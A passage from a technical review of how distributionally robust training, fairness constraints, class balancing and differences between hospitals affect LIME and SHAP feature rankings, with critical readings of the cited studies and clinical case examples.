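| Training runs | 90% confidence interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.043 to 0.053 | Inconclusive |
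| 50 | −0.007 to 0.017 | No difference large enough to matter |

Neither result is significant in an ordinary test, but only the one with 50 runs supports the claim that the two scores are practically equal. With several thousand runs, the difference of 0.005 would become statistically significant but still be too small to matter.

The limits should apply to the scores as well as the ranks, since equal ranks don't imply equal scores. If the analyst checks many features, some will appear to differ by chance, so the tests for individual features need a correction for multiple comparisons.

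## What experiments on robust and rebalanced models have found

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that trains ERM and DRO models on the same tabular data and compares their LIME or SHAP rankings, with or without a retraining baseline, though it may have missed one. The available evidence comes from related experiments on fairness constraints, feature selection, photographs of animals and class balancing.

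### ERM and DRO on tabular data

Some experiments compare how well ERM and DRO models predict on tabular data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports scores on five public datasets for methods that don't use true group labels. The table shows the average scores.

| Training | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
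| ERM (neural network) | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| CVaR DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Chi-square DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

The differences on individual datasets were large and went in both directions, which the averages don't show. KL DRO, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence as its distance, had a worst-group score of 59.7 on one dataset, compared with 50.1 for ERM, but 19.4 on another, compared with 28.5 for ERM. Models that differ this much may well have different feature rankings, but the rankings alone wouldn't show whether the robust model was better.

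A ranking from a single DRO run may also be unreliable. *Contextures* (2025) trained a small neural network to predict reoffending and tracked its test accuracy during training. Accuracy was steady with ERM, but with CVaR and chi-square DRO it fluctuated and was lower, even for the worst-off group. The likely cause is that these objectives are sensitive to recording errors. After the researchers removed the 1,000 training cases that ERM fitted worst, in five rounds of 200, both DRO methods became stable and did better than ERM. Adding wrong labels made them unstable again. On data like these, stopping training a little earlier or later could change the DRO model's ranking, so a retraining baseline from ERM runs alone would probably be too narrow.

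The effect of group DRO also depends on the model it starts from. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied group DRO to classifiers already trained with ERM. Their training losses were often close to zero, so the weights hardly moved and the gains were smaller than expected. Explanations from before and after such a run would look alike, but this would be little evidence about the effect of training with group DRO from scratch.

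### Fairness constraints

The closest comparison of tabular rankings is still Anderson and Visweswaran's, which used a fairness constraint. The rankings changed more for some groups than they did overall. For the neural network that predicts bleeding, the rankings with and without the constraint had a correlation of 0.91 over all patients and 0.92 for Black patients, but only 0.76 for non-Black patients. For the random forest that predicts reoffending, the correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.72 for Black defendants.

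Their table of correlations doesn't compare two models trained the same way, so it doesn't show how much of this is chance. In the freight study, tree ensembles retrained with the same objective had correlations of only 0.76 to 0.79. Chance also affects some ranks more than others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked the features of 100 models of credit card default. The credit limit came first in 96 of them and second in the other four, while the ranks of the features in the middle varied. A high correlation can also hide a change in a single feature. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cut age into three bins. The median correlation between a person's rankings before and after was at least 0.979, but age moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME.

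*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) examined individual predictions under a constraint that evens out how often each group gets a positive prediction. The constraint spread the Shapley contributions over more features and made the dominant ones less dominant, except where reducing them would have lowered accuracy too much. The explanations cover only one random case per setting, and randomness in the mitigation method adds some variation, according to the paper.

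### Choosing features for several populations

Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection*, studied a different robust problem. A clinic network might want to shorten a questionnaire to $k$ questions and then fit a separate model in each clinic. If $R_i(S)$ is the error of the best model for population $i$ that uses only the features in $S$, the aim is

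$$\min_{|S|=k}\ \max_i\ R_i(S)$$

Trying every set of features would take too long, so their method adds random noise to each feature and adjusts the amounts. It uses noise because a model can't recover the information that noise destroys, whereas it could undo scaling by multiplying the feature back up. The method looks for noise levels that keep predictions accurate for the worst-off population, with a penalty that pushes the noise up, and then selects the $k$ features with the least noise. It fits only one model per population, at the start.

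They also compared ordinary and DRO versions of the lasso and of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. These rankings use lasso coefficients and XGBoost's built-in importance scores instead of LIME or SHAP, but they still come from the same data under two objectives. In the first simulation, three populations share 15 features. The table shows the true coefficients of seven of these features and their averages across the populations, which would be the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the pooled data if the features were independent and equally spread.

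| Feature | A (40% of cases) | B (35%) | C (25%) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

Feature 0 has a strong effect in both A and B, but the effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the pooled data. An ordinary lasso limited to five features should therefore pick features 5 to 9, which are all useless for population A. The errors of the models that Swaroop and colleagues trained on each selection are consistent with this prediction. A model that always predicts the average has an error of 1.

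| Selection method | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| DRO lasso | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Their method | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Swaroop and colleagues don't list the features that the two lassos chose, but the errors strongly suggest which ones they were. Features 5 to 9 would leave 56% of the variance unexplained in B and 11% in C, which almost exactly matches the ordinary lasso's errors. Replacing feature 9 with feature 0 would give errors of 0.50, 0.28 and 0.27, which match the DRO lasso's. So the robust objective probably changed one of the top five features and halved the worst error.

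The robust objective clearly changed which features were selected here, although the DRO version also standardized each population separately, which may have contributed. The DRO lasso may still not use feature 0 well, because it fits a single model to everyone, and a coefficient that improves predictions for population A worsens them for population B. The feature becomes useful only when each population gets its own model.

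The effect of the objective depended on the data and the model class. In a second simulation with 50 features and some nonlinear effects, the DRO lasso lowered the worst error from 0.47 to 0.42 but raised the error in population A from 0.05 to 0.41. The two versions of XGBoost had nearly the same errors. On census income data, models trained on the features selected by the ordinary lasso and the DRO lasso were 71.6% and 72.0% accurate for men, a difference well within the variation between runs.

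The method's own feature order was fairly consistent. Over three random seeds on the first simulated dataset, it selected the same ten features:

- 0, 7, 1, 5, 8, 6, 9, 2, 10, 3
- 0, 7, 1, 8, 5, 9, 6, 2, 10, 3
- 0, 7, 5, 1, 8, 6, 9, 2, 10, 3

The first two positions and the last three never changed, and the top five were always the same set. The Spearman correlations between the orders range from 0.95 to 0.99. Swaroop and colleagues write that the baselines, especially the ordinary versions, varied much more and often picked features that had no effect. This is easy to understand for the lasso, because once it has picked the six features with large pooled coefficients, the remaining useful ones have coefficients of 0.4 or less, and some are too small to tell from noise. However, three seeds on one simulated dataset of 36,000 cases are only weak evidence of what would happen on a hospital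 table.

In the most impressive result on real data, a model using seven features chosen by the proposed method explained 97% to 98% of the variation in household income in three US states, while a model using XGBoost's choice explained almost none. This deserves some suspicion because household income is rarely that predictable. One of the survey columns may contain nearly the same information as household income.

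### Animals at new camera locations

In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind UrbanCars, directly compared explanations of ERM and robust models. They used about 11,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at four locations, testing on each location in turn after training on the other three. The robust methods were group DRO and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for a representation on which the same classifier works best in every training location.

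They explained each model with Grad-CAM and measured the fidelity of the heat maps. Fidelity here means something different than it does for LIME. They started from a blurred photograph, restored the pixels from most to least important according to the heat map, and tracked the model's score for the correct animal. If the score rises early, fidelity is high.

| Training | Fidelity, training locations | Fidelity, new location | Relative drop |
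|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.778 | 0.584 | 25% |
| Group DRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 20% |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 15% |

Li and colleagues write that the robust methods "perform even worse than the classic ERM" in the robustness of their explanations. This claim concerns heat maps they inspected by eye, which also highlighted background such as tree branches. The fidelity scores don't support it. At new locations, Group DRO had slightly higher fidelity than ERM, and both robust methods' fidelity fell less than ERM's. IRM had lower fidelity than ERM there, but it had also started much lower.

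Still, group DRO's small advantage comes entirely from one location, so it is no reason to prefer the method. At that location, group DRO's heat maps scored 0.678 and ERM's 0.517, but group DRO was less accurate, at 41.2% against 49.8%. ERM's heat maps scored higher at the other three locations, with an average of 0.606 against 0.570. The conclusion of Li and colleagues is better supported by a second benchmark, which they don't cite for it. On this benchmark, made of four collections of everyday photographs, ERM had a fidelity of 0.819 on new collections, compared with 0.766 for group DRO and 0.760 for IRM.

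High fidelity also doesn't mean that a model relies on good features. If a model recognizes coyotes by the branches behind them and the heat map correctly marks the branches, restoring those pixels first will quickly raise the model's score for "coyote". The fidelity scores measure how well Grad-CAM describes each model. Comparing which features the models rely on would require something like the background swaps in UrbanCars.

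### Training with constraints on explanations

Li and colleagues blame the existing methods for putting no constraint on explanations, and propose one that does. It takes two training photographs $x$ and $x'$ of the same kind of animal from different locations and blends them, with a random share $t$ of the first:

$$\tilde x=t\,x+(1-t)\,x'$$

If $g(x)$ is the explanation for $x$, the explanation of the blend should equal the same blend of the two explanations. Training adds a penalty for the discrepancy $D$ between them, and another for large explanations:

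$$\ell+\lambda\,D\big(g(\tilde x),\ t\,g(x)+(1-t)\,g(x')\big)+\gamma\big(\|g(x)\|_1+\|g(x')\|_1\big)$$

The second penalty is there because a model could satisfy the first with an explanation that credits every pixel equally.

With this method, accuracy at new camera locations rose from 46.1% to 53.0% and fidelity from 0.584 to 0.644. To see which part was responsible, Li and colleagues left out one penalty at a time and tested on one of the four photograph collections.

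| Training | Inconsistency of explanations (ERM = 1) | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.000 | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.909 | 0.756 | 78.1% |
| Size penalty only | 0.364 | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both penalties | 0.773 | 0.772 | 80.2% |

The least accurate model has the most consistent explanations. A model that has become less sensitive to everything can easily score well on consistency, because shrinking every explanation toward zero also shrinks the differences between them. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the main results for the same collection, inconsistency falls by 80%, from 1.120 for ERM to 0.229 for the full method, while the table above implies a fall of 23%.

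For a linear model on tabular data, the consistency penalty would have no effect if the explanation is the gradient of the model's output. That gradient equals the coefficients for every case, so blending the explanations of two cases changes nothing. The ERM model in the running example would have a consistency penalty of zero even though it relies mainly on the ward code. Only the size penalty would remain, which is an ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients, the same kind that Wasserstein DRO gives for logistic regression under one choice of distance.

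Li and colleagues also used data on urban land, with nine attributes for each of about a million grid cells. They call these data tabular but turned them into small images for a neural network. They compared only ERM with their own method, so this part of the study has no result for group DRO or IRM.

### Why class balancing is a different intervention

Many more studies look at explanations after class balancing, which evens out the number of cases with each outcome. Random oversampling repeats cases from the rare class, random undersampling discards cases from the common class, and SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates new rare cases by interpolating between existing ones.

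Resampling fixes the new training distribution in advance, whereas DRO searches for the distribution with the highest loss. Random oversampling works much like fixed class weights. In the running example, the ward code is right for 90% of the patients in each class, so changing the class weights doesn't change its accuracy. The least-squares coefficients remain 0.26 and 0.59 under any class weights, even if only one patient in ten deteriorates. Giving more weight to patients with a misleading code would lower the ward code's coefficient, but class balancing doesn't do that.

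Weights can also change importance scores by design. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) chooses weights that make a feature independent of the other features, so that its score no longer depends on the information they share. In the running example, such weights would change the coefficients to about 0.40 for the laboratory value and 0.47 for the ward code. The ward code would still rank first because these weights preserve its association with the outcome.

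### Changes in model behavior after balancing

Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2023), in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, applied six balancing methods to 21 real datasets and trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Their main tool was the partial dependence profile, the average prediction when every case gets the same value $z$ for feature $j$:

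$$h_j(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{i,-j},\,z)$$

They drew this curve for the model trained on the original data and the one trained on balanced data, then took the standard deviation of the difference between the two curves. The result is 0 for parallel curves and 0.58 for a line rising from 0 to 1 compared with one falling from 1 to 0.

Stando and colleagues found that balancing the data significantly changed how models behaved. Every balancing method had a large effect on logistic regression, while random oversampling had the smallest effect on XGBoost. Near Miss, which keeps only the common cases that lie close to rare ones, changed behavior the most and sometimes made predictions much worse.

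The change measured for logistic regression does not necessarily mean that the model's coefficients changed. The measure used by Stando and colleagues ignores a vertical shift of the curve, but a shift in the log-odds also changes the curve's shape on the probability scale. Suppose the log-odds are $z-3$ before balancing and $z$ afterwards, for values of $z$ spread evenly from −2 to 2. The coefficient is 1 in both models, but the measure is 0.18. Stando and colleagues also simulated data from a logistic formula with fixed coefficients, and the measured change grew with the imbalance. A larger shift in the intercept would produce that pattern even if the coefficients stayed the same.

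They also compared permutation importance, and the results were partly different. Near Miss again caused the most changes, but after random oversampling the random forest had fewer significant changes than XGBoost. They don't describe a retraining baseline for either measure.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) shows how much balancing can distort the probabilities that LIME usually explains. The study covers five datasets, two kinds of tree ensemble and ten seeds. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.052 without balancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with random oversampling and 0.186 with random undersampling.

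Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data and not from rebalancing the objective. Only the undersampling results clearly support this, since class weights and repeated cases gave similar results. A standard correction for the new class proportions worked for undersampling but failed for SMOTE, because the invented cases also change how the features are distributed within the rare class. This finding is more useful for explanations, since it suggests that explaining log-odds instead of probabilities should remove most of the effect of random balancing in a well-specified logistic regression, but not all of the effect of SMOTE.

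### Disagreement among similarly accurate models

Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods*, tested whether balancing makes equally good models disagree more. On 20 datasets, they trained sets of tree-based models with and without balancing and kept those whose loss was within 0.05 of the best model's. After balancing, the models' predictions conflicted with the best model's more often. Partial balancing, to 1.25 common cases per rare case, did not differ significantly from complete balancing, but that ratio is still nearly balanced for datasets that started at up to 130 to 1.

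They found no significant change in what they call variable importance order discrepancy. For the best model $f_R$ and the other models $f$ in the set, they define it as

$$\zeta=\max_f\ \tau(f_R,f)$$

where $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation between two importance rankings. The name and the formula don't match. Kendall correlation measures agreement, so its maximum belongs to the model that agrees most with the best one. If three rivals have correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, $\zeta$ is 0.9, and the rival with the nearly unrelated ranking has no influence on it. Read literally, the formula would always give 1, because the set includes the best model itself. Cavus and Biecek plot a range of values, so they must have computed something slightly different.

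Even with a better formula, the result would not show that balancing does not change rankings. Cavus and Biecek compare models within each set, but not the original models with the balanced ones. If balancing moved the same feature from first to fifth place in every model, the models would agree as much as before. They say their finding contradicts an earlier study of blockchain data, in which one version of SMOTE changed feature importance on both datasets. Both findings can be true, because the earlier study compared rankings across balancing methods.

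### Less stable explanations

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* tested whether SMOTE makes SHAP explanations more sensitive to small errors in the data. It made 20 copies of each of 100 test cases, with random noise of about 3% in the numerical features, and explained them all. If $\phi_j(x)$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for case $x$, and $x'_k$ is the $k$-th copy, the stability score is

$$1-\frac{\frac1{20}\sum_k\sum_j v_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j v_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}$$

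with a floor at 0. The weight $v_j$ is proportional to one over the feature's rank, so a change in the top feature counts most. The table gives average scores without SMOTE and with it.

| Data | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customers leaving | 0.954 → 0.955 | 0.848 → 0.858 | 0.879 → 0.821 | 0.903 → 0.870 |
| German credit risk | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.894 → 0.910 | 0.930 → 0.905 | 0.969 → 0.956 |
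| Employees leaving | 0.936 → 0.772 | 0.808 → 0.761 | 0.936 → 0.700 | 0.961 → 0.867 |

The effect ranges from nothing to a fall of 0.236 for LightGBM on the employee data, where only 16% of people left. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The paper's text gives 0.931 and 0.690 for that LightGBM result, while its table of confidence intervals gives 0.932 and 0.722. If these numbers come from separate runs, scores can vary by about 0.02 between runs, which is more than any of the three increases. The large falls on the employee data are much larger than that.

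Part of the fall may have come from the model getting better at identifying leavers. SMOTE raised the random forest's F1 score on the employee data from 0.17 to 0.33. This score combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that flags almost nobody may change its output little under noise, and its explanations may then be stable too. Across random forests, the stability of a case's prediction and the stability of its explanation had a correlation of 0.72. The paper tested LIME only on models trained without SMOTE, so SMOTE's effect on LIME is unknown.

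### Rankings, stability and reliance

Rankings, stability and reliance can each change without the others changing. Suppose the analyst in the running example raises the share of weight on patients with a misleading ward code from 10% to 15%. The ward code's coefficient falls from 0.59 to 0.46, and the laboratory value's rises from 0.26 to 0.34. Both LIME and SHAP still rank the ward code first, but the model's reliance has changed enough to raise accuracy for patients with a misleading code from 11% to 35%.

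The stability of explanations can change while the feature ranking stays the same. If the ERM model rounds the laboratory value to the nearest whole number before using it, much as a tree cuts a feature into steps, the value's mean absolute SHAP score falls only from 0.31 to 0.30. But when a patient's value goes from 0.49 to 0.51, its contribution now jumps from 0 to 0.26. The stability score in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* would reflect this jump, but it wouldn't reflect a switch from the ward code to the laboratory value if the new explanations were equally stable.

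A ranking can also change while the predictions for real patients stay the same, for example when the hospital stores the ward code in three identical columns. The correlations reported by Anderson and Visweswaran can't rule out such a change. Stando and colleagues come closest to measuring reliance, because partial dependence and permutation importance both change a feature and observe the model's output. The studies of last-layer retraining measured only the harm, using accuracy in the worst group. To find out whether DRO changed a tabular model's reliance on the ward code, an analyst would have to train both models several times, change that column in the input to each, and compare the outputs.

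## Why rankings from different sites are hard to compare

A retraining baseline shows how much rankings vary by chance. It is not enough to compare rankings from different hospitals, because the patients, the records and often the models also differ.

### Three comparisons

Studies compare rankings across sites in three ways:

- **One model at two sites.** The model is fixed, so a difference comes from the patients, the records or the explanation method.
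- **Two models on the same patients.** Each model comes from a different site. If the explanation settings match, a difference comes from the models.
- **Each model at its own site.** A difference can come from any of these sources.

Hospitals can explain their own models without sharing anything, but the results are the hardest to interpret. *Multicenter comparative analysis of local and aggregated data training strategies*, a study of COVID-19 outcomes at 14 Brazilian hospitals, computed Shapley values for each hospital's best model. C-reactive protein, respiratory rate and age scored high at most hospitals, while the importance of other predictors varied. But the models also differed in algorithm, with three kinds of boosted trees among them, and in training data, since some hospitals did best with a model trained partly on other hospitals' data.

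Comparisons between sites should also keep the model class fixed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found on 24 datasets that tree-based and linear models had systematically different SHAP and LIME scores even when their predictions were identical.

### One model, two rankings

Suppose a linear model has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8 for two features. The first feature's standard deviation is 1 at site A and 2 at site B, while the second's is 1 at both. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation gives the size of a typical contribution.

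| Site | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The ranking reverses although the model is the same. SHAP gives the same result. For a linear model with independent features, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, use the formula

$$\phi_j(x)=a_j(x_j-\mu_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the coefficient and $\mu_j$ the feature's mean. With normally distributed features, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.40 and 0.64 at site A and 0.80 and 0.64 at site B. Both rankings are correct, because the first feature really does cause more of the variation in predictions at site B. They just aren't evidence of two different models.

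Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, consider a fixed model whose explanations change by at most $L$ times the change in a patient's features. The average explanations at two sites then differ by at most $L\,W(P,P')$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the sites' populations, $P$ and $P'$. The same limit holds for averaged absolute scores, since taking absolute values can't increase a difference.

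In the example, $L$ is 0.5 for the first feature and the distance between its two distributions is 0.80, so the limit is 0.40. The feature's SHAP score rose by exactly this amount, and a larger rise would have needed another cause. The limit doesn't apply to default LIME, because its coefficients jump at bin boundaries.

In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on 8,823 patients in Calgary. They ran SHAP on patients from elsewhere in Canada to see whether the model's "reasoning transferred." But they used the same trees everywhere, so SHAP could only show how those trees behaved on other patients.

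Differences in those patients' records can change the scores. Dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) was recorded in 75.6% of patients in Calgary and 60.0% in Edmonton. In a linear model, that difference alone would make the SHAP score of a dyslipidemia feature 30% higher in Edmonton, by the earlier formula $2p(1-p)|a|$. Predictive performance is better evidence that the model transferred. The 15-variable version had an AUC of 0.698 in Calgary and 0.687 in Edmonton.

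### Reference data

Sites usually supply their own reference data, which can also reverse a ranking. The table gives average absolute LIME coefficients for the same linear model, with normally distributed features and default quartile bins. Each cell lists the first feature's coefficient, then the second's.

| Reference data | Site A's patients | Site B's patients |
|---|---|---|
| From site A | 0.57, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.91 |
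| From site B | 0.69, 0.91 | 1.14, 0.91 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.71, 0.91 | 1.05, 0.91 |

For site B's patients, the first feature ranks first with site B's reference data and second with site A's. With site A's data, LIME draws its copies from a narrower range, so varying the first feature changes the output less. Using the mixed data for everyone removes this effect, but the two groups' rankings still differ because the patients themselves differ.

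SHAP measures each feature's contribution relative to reference data. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates this with a model that adds up its features. If the reference data are all zeros, each feature's SHAP value equals the feature's own value. If they are 100 cases spread evenly between 0 and 10, the SHAP values are about 5 lower, so the SHAP value of a feature equal to 3 drops from 3 to about −2.

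Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, explained a credit model's prediction for one applicant by comparing the applicant with three reference groups. Monthly income mattered most when the comparison was with all applicants or with those who had repaid their loans. When it was with those who had defaulted, late payments and the use of existing credit mattered more, and the contribution of credit use changed sign. A hospital that treats mostly severe cases would also provide a one-sided reference group.

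Woźnica and colleagues count LIME among the methods that depend on the data only indirectly. *VARSHAP* (2025) gives some support for this. It explained the same point in two datasets that differed only far from that point, and LIME's scores were more consistent than SHAP's. But a change in a feature's spread can affect default LIME considerably, as in the table above.

Correlations between features matter for some versions of SHAP, which replace a feature with values that fit the patient's other features. Suppose a linear model uses only the second of two normally distributed features, with coefficient $b$. If the features have equal spread and correlation $\rho$, this version gives the first feature a score of

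$$\frac{\rho\,b\,(x_1-\mu_1)}{2}$$

A feature the model ignores would score zero at a site where it is unrelated to a feature the model uses, but not at a site where the two are correlated.

### Missing values and measurement

Sites also differ in what they record. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, combined records that included blood tests with a much larger telephone survey that did not. They replaced the missing test results with the median, so blood glucose and HbA1c, the tests that define diabetes, were each constant across 71.7% of the training records. Kishore and Navaneethan report that this suppressed the SHAP scores of both tests.

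Some of that effect would occur even in an unchanged model. If the filled-in value is close to the average, patients without a test contribute almost nothing to the score, so a linear model's average score would fall by about 72%. LIME has an additional problem when the real values fall equally above and below the median, because all three quartiles then equal the median and only two bins remain. LIME then puts everyone without a glucose test in the same bin as patients with low glucose.

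Measurement error can make a feature look more important. Suppose site B in the running example has a less precise analyzer, which raises the noise variance of the laboratory value from 1 to 4. The value's standard deviation rises from 1.41 to 2.24, so its typical contribution in an unchanged model grows by 58%, even though the test is less informative about the patient.

Unit changes can have a much larger effect. The number for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is about 88 times as large in micromoles per liter as in milligrams per deciliter. If one hospital forgot to convert its values, creatinine would probably rank first there.

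### Shifts in patients and shifts in outcomes

Sites can differ in their mix of patients, or in the risks of patients with the same recorded features. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) calls the first an X-shift and the second a Y|X-shift. Its benchmark uses census and traffic data and divides each loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift.

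Their main analysis covers 169 pairs of source and target data in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points. Y|X-shifts accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, although the share is given as 80% in the paper's introduction. For example, when they applied income models from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy dropped by 10.3 points, and Y|X-shifts accounted for 89% of the drop. They suspect the cause is usually a missing feature, such as local economic conditions. Hospital records also lack many such features, but the benchmark includes no hospital data.

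A Y|X-shift can leave a fixed model's ranking unchanged. In the running example, suppose site B assigns patients to whichever ward has a free bed. Both ward codes are still equally common, and the laboratory values are distributed as before. The ERM model's averaged LIME coefficients therefore remain 1.18 for the ward code and 0.43 for the laboratory value, while its accuracy falls from 91% to about 56%. A model trained at site B would ignore the ward code, so comparing the two models' explanations on the same patients would reveal the shift.

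To separate the two kinds of shift, Liu and colleagues compare sites on a shared population. If a type of patient $x$ has frequency $p(x)$ at one site and $q(x)$ at the other, its shared frequency is

$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

For example, if 10% of patients at site A and 40% at site B are on dialysis, dialysis patients make up 18% of the shared population. Patients of a type that only one site treats are left out of it. Liu and colleagues reweight each site's cases to match the shared population, train a model on each reweighted set, and look for cases where the two models' predictions differ. The predictions of the California and Puerto Rico models differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs.

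### Monitoring explanations

Hospitals often use a model on new patients long before they know the outcomes. Mougan and colleagues developed a detector that looks for changes in the explanations instead. It works in four steps:

1. Train the model at the original site.
2. Compute SHAP values for held-out patients from that site and for the new patients.
3. Label each set of SHAP values with its source, and train a simple classifier to tell the two sources apart.
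4. Check the classifier's AUC. A value near 0.5 means that it found no difference. If it did find one, its coefficients indicate which features' explanations changed.

The detector can find changes that tests on single features miss. Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict the product of two unrelated features, then raised the correlation between the features to 0.2. Each feature kept the same distribution, so testing them separately found nothing, but the SHAP values clearly differed. The detector also ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use, while a test on the raw data would flag them.

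The detector uses the same model on both groups, so an alarm doesn't mean that the model has changed. The predictions may also be no worse than before. Suppose the correct model is $x_1+x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. If the two ranges are swapped, the explanations change, but the model is still correct and its predictions have the same distribution.

The detector can also miss a model's failure. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes a case where two features swap their effects on the outcome while their distributions stay the same. The old model gets the same kinds of input as before, so it produces the same explanations. The explanations differ only for a second model trained on new cases with known outcomes.

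If each site has its own model, differences in either the patients or the models could trigger an alarm, so monitoring can't show that a robust objective made one site's model rely on different features. It is still useful for deciding when to look more closely at a model in use.

### Intensive care for children

In *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues (2024) used LIME to investigate why a model had failed at a new hospital. The model consists of four neural networks that predict whether a child in hospital will be in intensive care at different times over the next 30 hours. Patel and colleagues had trained it on data from many hospitals, where its AUC was about 0.95. At Children's National Hospital in Washington, its AUC was 0.49 to 0.55, about the same as guessing. When they trained new networks there with the same variables and methods,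 the AUC was 0.91 to 0.94.

They explained only cases with a predicted risk between 0.245 and 0.255. This left 201 or 202 cases for each Washington network and between 953 and 2,328 for each multi-hospital network. For each case they listed the 30 most important variables, then counted how often each variable appeared in these lists.

Of the 30 most frequent variables in the multi-hospital networks, 20% to 30% were missing from the corresponding Washington list. The paper also reports that 17% to 25% of the variables on the Washington list were missing from the multi-hospital list. Two lists of 30 must each lack the same number of the other's variables, so at least one of these ranges needs an explanation.

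Only the Washington list included average coma score and several kinds of medication. The hospital sends every child who needs hourly neurological checks to intensive care, and every child under three on continuous bronchodilators, which open the airways. Patel and colleagues conclude that such local practices may partly explain why the multi-hospital model failed.

The explanation is plausible, but the LIME results are weak evidence for it. Patel and colleagues explained each network on its own test data, so coma scores could have moved up the ranking because the Washington children were different or because staff recorded the scores differently. The predicted risks within the narrow band are nearly equal, so differences in the probability scale can't account for much of the result. But two models can give the same risk to very different children, and the band excludes everyone at high risk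 and covers only about 0.3% of the six-hour periods in the Washington test data.

Counting appearances in the top 30 also discards the size of each effect. A variable that always ranks first has the same frequency as one that always ranks thirtieth. The estimates are less precise for Washington. For a variable that appears in the top 30 in half of all cases, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 201 cases and 2 points with 2,328. These margins don't include variation from retraining.

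An AUC near 0.5 could also point to a data problem. Different admission rules would probably weaken the predictions, but very sick children should still be more likely to need intensive care than healthier ones. A mismatch in units, codes or the handling of missing values could bring the predictions closer to chance. Applying LIME to the multi-hospital networks' predictions for Washington patients might reveal such a mismatch, for instance if one variable had an implausibly large effect in every case.

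### Kidney injury at six health systems

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, studied a similar loss of performance. They trained boosted trees at one US health system to predict kidney injury within 48 hours, applied them unchanged at five others, and then refitted them at each. For moderate to severe injury, the original model had an AUC of 0.81 at its own site and 0.68 to 0.80 at the others. Refitting usually helped, and at one site it raised the AUC for injury of any severity from 0.71 to 0.83.

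They ranked the features by gain, which is how much each feature improved the trees during training, so each ranking describes the model at one site. They used SHAP only to show how risk changes with a feature's value. Creatinine, age, height, body mass index, hemoglobin and a measure of blood clotting were important at all six sites. Many medications and laboratory tests were important at only one or two.

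Song and colleagues attribute the loss of performance to differences in risk factors between populations, but their analysis suggests that differences in how the sites coded their data were part of the problem. Only 1,933 of the original site's 38,920 variables existed at all six sites. The second most important variable in the original model was a specific code for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic, and that code was missing from all the other sites' data. The sites recorded the drug at different levels of detail.

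Because the model treats missing codes as zero, it handled every patient at the other sites as if they had never received vancomycin. A refitted model couldn't rank the code at all. Glucose was similarly split between blood serum tests and test strips. Combining equivalent codes before training would show how much of the disagreement between sites remains.

Even a shared feature could have different effects. Higher hemoglobin went with higher risk at one site and lower risk at another, although the paper's results and discussion are inconsistent about which site was which. Song and colleagues suggest this happened because the more severe cases at one site had higher recorded hemoglobin. That difference could come from the patients or from how the hospitals measured hemoglobin, and the ranking can't show which.

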